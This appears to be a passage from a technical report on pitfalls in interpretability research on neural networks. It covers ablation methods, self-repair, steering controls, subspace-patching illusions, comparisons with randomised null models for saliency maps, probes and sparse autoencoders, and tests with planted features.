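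The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network gives a third answer, "C", only when a context signal exceeds 1. After the patch, a signal of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would see nothing wrong.

Grant and colleagues trained subspace patches to produce activations close to natural ones that have the intended values. In a Llama-based model, this brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They caution that this training makes hidden pathways less likely but can't rule them out.

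### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with some other value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways the replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

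Suppose a component outputs 11 on half the prompts and 9 on the rest. Replacing both values with 10 deletes the information about which half a prompt belongs to. Replacing them with 0 deletes the same information, but also gives later layers a value far outside the range they normally receive.

Li and Janson propose replacing the output with whichever constant harms the model least. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so deletion is complete, and any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. The same reasoning covers a value from a randomly drawn prompt. They compared methods on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, ablating one attention head or block of neurons at a time:

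| Method | Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Value from another prompt, drawn at random | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | Value from the same sentence with other names | 88.9% | 1 |
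| Optimal | The least harmful constant | 100% | 0.907 |

So for a typical component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, which changes little besides the names.

However, replacing a component's output with the best constant can make the component look unimportant if it contributes the same useful output on every prompt in the task, because the constant can supply that output. Mean ablation has the same weakness because it leaves a head's average output in place. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean ablation of either of two groups of heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so it could barely distinguish the groups. The paper therefore used zero ablation, but it treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete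 removal.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it had linked to school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by only about 6 points, so the size of the drop depended on which heads were ablated.

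Ablation methods that give similar results when researchers remove a circuit can disagree when researchers keep the circuit and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when the experimenters removed the components they had identified. When they kept only those components, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation but 3% with resampling. Some components outside a circuit make the predicted word less likely, and setting them to zero removes that effect, so the circuit looks better for a reason unrelated to how it works.

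### Components that take over

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted word, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond.

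The total effect of ablating a layer should usually be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that it was smaller for most layers and prompts. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the predicted word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly adds 1 to the score might lower it by only 0.3.

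An earlier study found similar backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that they came from training with dropout. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for the effect. They speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes restoring more than the head had contributed. Part of it came from the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the sum of all the layers' outputs. Removing one output can make the sum smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.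 "Backup" may therefore be a misleading word for some of the recovery, since no other component has taken over the missing head's function.

A weak ablation effect is poor evidence that a component does nothing, because later components may compensate for its loss. Researchers can check for this by measuring the direct effects of later components before and after the ablation.

### Would any large push do the same?

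In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If the model starts answering in English after they add an "English" direction, the direction may represent English. But the model may switch to English whenever something disturbs its activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English even when the experimenters added random vectors of the same length. The language direction still worked better in every comparison, but only the difference between the two effects is evidence about that direction.

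A single random direction is a weak control because it can have its own effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the language model OLMo towards or away from a category of story events labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a single random direction lowered the share of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 points. The "social" direction had much larger effects, raising the share by 24 and 34 points relative to the random one.

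Random vectors are also a weak control because a random direction is unlikely to match anything the model uses. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore added two stricter controls. It built directions from the same examples with shuffled labels, and it tested directions that disrupted answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. The real directions scored 0.124 on average for moving behaviour the intended way, while all three kinds of control stayed near zero. The effect was specific to the real directions, but the paper notes that this doesn't show that a direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

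An intervention can have a specific effect and still work differently from the model's normal computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Llama to translate English words into Spanish after prompts whose example translations were shuffled. Their vector was 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts. It achieved 82% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and every later one. A vector of natural size did almost nothing, and copying in the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer alone achieved less than 2% of that effect. In Qwen, the vector for putting verbs into the past tense was 77 times the natural size, and several other structured directions of that length also worked. Shih and colleagues had picked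 settings where steering was strong, so the results don't show how common this mismatch is.

They also built a case in which an edit does change the information the model uses to compute its answer. They trained a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They altered the internal representation of the written state without changing the text. Under two sets of rules, the model's next step followed the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. When they changed the upcoming move, the answer changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards one answer.

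### A direction that seems to carry a variable

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. To copy the part of activation s that lies along a direction v of length 1 into activation h, they compute

h′ = h + (v·s − v·h)v,

where v·h measures how far h extends along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can give the right output for the wrong reason.

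In their example, a network turns its input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, so y always equals x. The first number in h is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the original input is 1 and the researcher patches from a run with input 5, so h = (1, 0, 1) and s = (5, 0, 5). The chosen direction combines the disconnected and dormant numbers: v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Then

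h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves as though its input were 5, which could be mistaken for evidence that the direction carries x. The patch has this effect because it combines the disconnected number, which differs between the inputs, with the dormant number, which affects the output. Patching either alone would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction in a block of layer 8 neurons to carry information about which name comes first, which the Mary and John circuit uses. The original circuit study had found no significant role for this block, but patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by logit difference, by 46.7%. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole block made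 the model slightly more confident in the right name. Such blocks have many disconnected directions because they have more neurons than outputs (3,072 and 768 in this case).

They also trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Patching along this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads don't read, and patching the whole activation gave 123.6%. The direction also closely matched the one to which those heads are most sensitive. These results all indicate that the model normally uses the direction.

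The same mechanism may explain why researchers can sometimes rewrite a fact, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that one popular editing method is roughly equivalent to intervening on a single direction, and that the effect nearly vanished without the disconnected part of that direction.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations can fail the same test. In the small network, everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) carries x. But the output depends only on how far the activation extends along (0, 2, 1), so most of (0, 0, 1) counts as disconnected. Patching with the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

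By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it looks better than the genuine one. If the researcher instead rescales what remains to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, both directions produce the full effect of 5. Either way, the test fails to identify the genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles. In a real model, though, such a rotation would have to mix a block's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses the block.

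Wu and colleagues also argue that the experiments failed to find anything, because the direction in layer 8 made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They correctly point out that a fall in a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference without changing the answer. But the direction's effect was substantial for a single component. GPT-2 Small started with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference brings them to about 6.5 to 1.

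Their criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may only have found a direction that produces one answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

Wu and colleagues agree that such directions are probably common in these blocks, but they reject the word "illusion" and see the directions as discoveries about how networks arrange information. Part of the dispute is about what it means for a direction to carry a variable. A successful patch supports the weaker claim that someone can control the answer through the direction. Makelov and colleagues have shown that it isn't enough to establish that the model normally uses the direction, and Wu and colleagues have shown that removing the disconnected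 part can't always settle whether it does.

The best evidence against the direction in layer 8 is that patching the whole block didn't have the same effect. An alternative explanation is that the block contains two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this implausible because the same coincidence would have to occur in many other blocks.

### Two pathways, several explanations

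The results of even a perfectly executed intervention may fit more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal components A and B copy it, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output still equals X. The circuit passes whether it contains A, B, or both.

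Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B tie. Nor does any other preference that treats them alike, since swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Intervening on A and B individually does settle the matter. For example, a researcher can set each of them to 1 while X is 0:

| Explanation | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
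|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 is ordinary activation patching from a run in which X is 1. Setting A to 0 while X is 1 leaves the output at 1 because of B, which rules out the explanation that A works alone. But a researcher who looked only for damage might wrongly conclude that A does nothing. A and B both do the same thing all the time, unlike in the Hydra effect, where later components change their behaviour after an ablation.

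Adding more kinds of intervention can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, two pathways may duplicate each other on some prompts but not others, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as one of four types of failure. The four types describe what is wrong with an inference, while the five errors in this report mostly describe how researchers come to make it, so the two lists overlap but don't match exactly.

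| Failure | What goes wrong | Connection with the five errors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, random seed or settings | Overfitting and p-hacking turn such accidents into findings |
| Poor fit | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind matches the network badly | Cherry-picked examples can hide the mismatch |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Confirmation bias can decide which one the researcher reports |
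| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Confounds cause this, as when a probe for obedience passes for a truth probe |

A larger sample helps only with estimation error. It wouldn't separate deletion from spoofing in zero ablation, for example.

### Checks

Researchers can repeat an ablation with several replacement values. If zero, mean and resample ablation all give a large effect, the effect is unlikely to come from a quirk of one replacement. If the results disagree, the paper should report each one, since the choice of replacement can change the conclusion as much as the choice of patching metric can. In steering experiments, researchers can similarly try a vector of natural size and compare the full-sized vector with many control vectors of the same length.

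A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with everything else ablated. In the two-pathway network, A and B are each sufficient but neither is necessary. Lan and colleagues describe a common requirement that removing any component of a circuit should make it worse. The circuit containing both A and B fails this requirement, although it is the only complete account of the network.

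Ablating A and B together would show that the network needs at least one of them. But GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers working with larger models can test only a fraction of the combinations, so they should start with components that contribute more when another component is ablated.

When several explanations remain consistent with the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the two-pathway network, a researcher who ran only the keep-one-circuit test should write that either pathway alone is enough to produce the output, not that "the circuit is A".

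### Must there be one true explanation?

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should discover it. On this view, the true explanation of the two-pathway network includes both A and B, and a researcher who reports only A is wrong even if A alone correctly predicts the network's behavior on all ordinary inputs. Realists still need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, which is hard to get because trained maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

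Pragmatists regard an explanation as a simplified model for answering particular questions, so different purposes can justify different explanations. For example, A alone is enough to predict Y from X, but someone who wants to stop the network from outputting 1 also has to know about B, because disabling A will change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist view, but holds that how well an explanation does is a matter of fact once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error.

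## Comparing results with randomised models

For nearly every interpretability finding, the method might have produced the same result whatever the network had learned. Researchers can test this by repeating the whole analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the proposed mechanism, usually the same network with random weights. If the real network's result is no better than the null model's, it isn't evidence that the network learned the mechanism.

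### Saliency maps after randomisation

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this idea to image models. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a Google model that classifies photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they drew saliency maps for the same photographs. A map that explains what the model learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

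In a second test, they shuffled the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained small networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Shuffling removed any real relationship between the pictures and their labels, so the networks could only guess on new pictures. If a saliency method gives the same maps for these networks as for networks trained on the correct labels, it can't be showing how a digit's shape relates to its label.

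The plainest saliency method, the gradient, measures how much the model's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Its maps changed substantially in both tests, so it passed. GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from the last layer that still tracks positions in the image, also passed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values as it goes back through the layers, which makes the map sharper. Its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, so it failed. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken one for a sensible explanation.

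Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the picture. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of pictures running from blank to complete before multiplying it by the picture. In the maps from both methods, a bird remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation, because multiplying a picture by random numbers leaves its outline visible, especially where the background is zero. But each pixel also has a sign, positive if it counts towards the answer and negative if it counts against, and the signs lost all relation to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random.

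Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. They warn that confirmation bias can lead people to read such edges as an explanation, since people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

### Disputes about the saliency tests

A method can fail the weight test even though it depends on the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute this to the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so the maps for a random network and a trained one could both highlight it, and the trained network's map would still be right.

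Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which the correct saliency map should differ from a random network's. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular list. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both for a random network. The method evidently responds to what a network has learned, at least on this task. The plain gradient also passed, so they suggest that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.

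Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that passing the test proves little. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on how much they vary together. A useless method that drew fresh random noise every time would produce maps with close to zero similarity, so it would pass with a top score. The measure therefore favours noisy methods, such as plain gradients.

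Binder and colleagues also point out that a network with random upper layers is still partly trained. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. They also tested the methods by blurring the regions that each map ranked as most important and measuring how much the model's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient on this measure, whereas the randomisation test had ranked the gradient higher.

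Guided backpropagation's maps for the original photographs stayed the same even when every layer was random, so the argument about lower layers can't explain its failure there. Nobody could have learned anything about the weights from those maps. But the disputes do show that how much a map changes is a poor basis for ranking methods, and that failing on one task doesn't mean a method fails on all of them.

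### Turning the comparison into a test

A single random network may be unusual, so researchers need several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a Monte Carlo test, meaning one that estimates a probability by random simulation. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data, and computes it for the real network. They then repeat the entire analysis, including the training of a new probe, on B null models. The p-value is

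p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among all B + 1 scores, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1).

With B = 20 random networks, if none scores as high as the real one, p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, which is just significant at the 0.05 level. If one does, p = 2/21 ≈ 0.095, which is not significant. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 ≈ 0.0099, and the result is still significant if four random networks score as high as the real one, since 5/101 ≈ 0.0495. The test is valid for any B, but with few random networks it can easily miss a real effect.

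Testing several layers brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. For the 12 layers of BERT, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042, which no result can reach with fewer than 239 random networks. Comparing the best layer's score with the best score in each random network requires fewer networks. The search over 32 layers used the same method with shuffled labels.

### Three probing results

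*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 null models. The first task used 1,000 sentences from film reviews, with a probe on each layer of BERT to predict whether the review was positive. The probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies of BERT. The later layers did show a clear upward trend. Anyone who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited BERT's training for accuracy that random weights could nearly match.

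In the second task, probes predicted each word's part of speech. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers were significantly better than the random copies. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already available in the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer) and remains after passing through random layers. The result to explain is therefore the trained network's improvement over the random one, which was much smaller than its improvement over guessing.

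In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. Earlier work had treated success at this as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. The experimenters kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe predicts. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Probes on the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above those on the random ones.

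That figure is so large partly because the random networks' scores varied very little. The paper describes the improvement in the trained layers as slight. Beating the null model also doesn't show that the later layers add geographical knowledge. Random layers lose some of the information in the embeddings, so a trained network that merely passed its embeddings along unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45 and beat the null model easily. To show that the later layers add something, a researcher also has to compare them with the embeddings.

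### Choosing a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null model and asks researchers to report which they used. The null models differ in how much of the real network they preserve, so getting the same result from the real network and a null model means something different for each kind.

| Null model | What it preserves | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
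| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | The words and the architecture are enough to produce the result |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Also what the model learned about single tokens | The information was already in the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | Everything the model learned elsewhere | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | Individual neurons have no special role in the result |
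| Shuffled labels | The activations themselves | The method can fit labels that mean nothing |
| Early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | Whatever the model had learned by then | The result needs little training |

Some combinations of method and randomisation are pointless. For example, an ordinary linear probe can undo a rotation, so it will score the same on rotated activations whatever the network has learned. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the top sentences for random directions in BERT showed patterns as often as the top sentences for neurons.

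The imaginary team with the lying detector could pass its prompts and replies through a fully randomised copy of the model. The copy has learned no facts, so nothing in it can represent whether a reply is false. If the probe scores an AUROC of 0.92 on the real model and 0.90 on the copy, it is almost certainly picking up the wording, such as the instruction to lie. If it scores 0.55 on the copy, its performance on the real model depends on training. That result doesn't rule out the instruction as a confound, because a trained model may represent an instruction to lie in a way that a random one doesn't.

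### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
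- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

In the control, the model receives a different input each time the same word occurs, so an SAE latent should have nothing to track.

The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each latent from its top examples. Given passages with certain tokens marked, the model then used the description to predict whether those were the tokens on which the latent was active. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control's scores stayed near chance. Measures of how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also much closer between trained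 and randomised models than between either and the control.

Another measure did separate them. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. A latent that is active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things than single words. In the randomised models it tended to stay low. Their latents were mostly detectors for one token or a few, which are easy to describe and so earn good scores.

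High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The control's latents also had consistently high entropy, because they followed no pattern and their activity was spread over many tokens. A latent is more likely to reflect learned abstraction if it has high entropy and a description that predicts its activity well, but a latent for a list of unrelated words could meet both conditions. Heap and colleagues regard the measure as preliminary.

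Why would a random network contain anything an SAE can use? Suppose an activation is a sum of two directions, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂),

which is again a sum of two directions with the same weights. If the embeddings are sums of a few meaningful directions, random matrices preserve that structure. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, small random networks with such steps made their inputs easier to rewrite with few directions, even when the inputs were pure noise. So some of the apparent structure could come from the architecture instead of the language, and the experiments don't settle how much.

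### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active and how strongly, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstructed activation. Korznikov and colleagues froze one of these halves at its random starting values and trained the rest as usual. In a milder version, which they call soft-frozen, they let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

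In their headline results, these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs. On automated interpretability, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. On sparse probing, where a classifier has to recognise a concept from a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. In causal editing, the experimenters swap latents so that, for instance, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The baseline scored 0.73 on this test and the trained SAE 0.72.

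No single baseline achieved all of this. The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, where 1 is perfect.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
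| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline results for sparse probing and editing come from different decoders. The frozen decoder produced the probing result but did badly at editing. The soft-frozen decoder produced the editing result and came close to the trained SAE on interpretability, but did worse at probing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

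The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can still turn partly towards learned features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction will practically never lie within 0.8 of any given feature, and infer that these SAEs can't have found real features. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activations consist of 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A latent that has moved as far as the limit allows can therefore be nearly thirty times as similar to a learned feature as a random direction typically is. Learned directions also seem to matter for editing. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681,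 and with a completely frozen decoder from the same kind of random start it was 0.562.

Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly ahead in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three training runs, so the remaining cases don't show that the two were equal.

In two of the three settings, the editing measure also could hardly have distinguished one version from another. It averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the other facts alone. An edit that does nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. One frozen SAE on Llama had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance,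 yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of that type.

### Does a match make the method worthless?

In these results, SAEs score as well on random networks, or with random parts, as they do without the randomisation. This would show that SAEs find nothing only if the null model contained nothing worth finding, the scores matched in general, and the score were sensitive to what SAEs are supposed to find. All three conditions are doubtful.

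A random language model's activations still carry information about the words it receives, as the untrained BERT's did. If an SAE latent in a random network is active on "Paris", a description saying so is correct, but it would be a mistake to cite the latent as something the network had learned. A frozen SAE also captures information, because it receives activations from a trained model and its unfrozen half learns from them. An encoder with 73,728 random directions to choose from can learn to combine them usefully without any one of them being a feature of the model.

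Some comparisons do find a gap between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues found clearly higher interpretability scores for a trained one-layer model than for a random one, and they found a gap themselves in the smallest Pythia model they tested. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a rare word usually has a meaning of its own, so an SAE can find interpretable latents in the input alone. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any simple pattern in the input. A random network is therefore a harder null model to beat in language than in chess.

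A method other than SAEs also found a clear gap between trained and random language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for small groups of activation dimensions that detect a concept. The average AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84 on three trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 on random copies. Of 175 features, none reached an AUROC of 0.75 in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. With only one random copy of each model, the Monte Carlo test could not give a p-value below 1/2 for any of them. The gap is still large enough to be persuasive if random copies of these models vary as little as those of Pythia-160M did.

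The average score may also hide real differences between the networks. Suppose all the latents in a random network detect single tokens, and their descriptions score 0.85 on average. In the trained network, 60% of latents detect single tokens and score 0.90, while the other 40% represent abstract ideas that are harder to describe and score 0.775. The average is again 0.85, even though only the trained network has latents for abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues interpret their own result this way, and claim only that the average score can't show whether SAEs capture what trained models learn.

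SAE researchers have replied similarly. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted Heap and colleagues' results as valid but attributed them partly to the pipeline that writes and scores the descriptions. The commenter adds that it is unsurprising for SAEs to learn features of the data rather than of the model. This defends SAEs as a sound method but makes them somewhat less useful for their usual purpose, since most people who train one on a model's activations hope to learn about the model.

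Independent work supports the complaint about metrics. Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of them failed several checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The others varied more across repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed, and were worse at distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones. Korznikov and colleagues took their sparse-probing measure from this suite. A gap of 0.03 on a noisy measure is equally weak evidence for and against a difference.

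Even if the metric is at fault, claims that relied on it lose that support. Suppose a paper argued that its SAE had found the model's own concepts because the latents scored 0.90. If latents from a random network score about the same, that argument fails. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs other evidence, such as latents that change the model's behaviour in ways that random directions don't. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their paper as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

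A proper comparison takes far more computing time for some methods than for others. A researcher can easily train a linear probe on a hundred random networks. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so a Monte Carlo test with B = 20 would take 240 hours for a single layer and setting. For SAEs on large models, researchers will probably be limited to two or three null models, which is enough to report the size of the gap and the spread between runs, but not a p-value below 0.05.

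## Testing methods where the right answer is known

Comparing a trained network with a random one can expose a method that finds structure where training put none, but it can't show that the method finds the right structure when there is some. Testing that requires knowing the right answer. Nobody knows it for an ordinary language model, so researchers build a known structure into a model themselves.

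### Planted features

Besides freezing parts of SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which is more help than a researcher working on a real model gets. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

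In the simpler of two settings, every feature was active equally often. The TopK SAE, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs enforce the limit less strictly and recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, only has to average 20 active latents over a batch. It found 3 of the 3,200 features, yet its explained variance was about 0.67, which many researchers would consider fairly good.

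In the second setting, some features were far more common than others, as seems true of real models. The most common appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

Nearly all the recovered features were common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE therefore gains little accuracy by learning the rest. The 43% of features that TopK recovered may be enough to describe a typical activation, but a safety researcher may be looking for something rare, such as deception.

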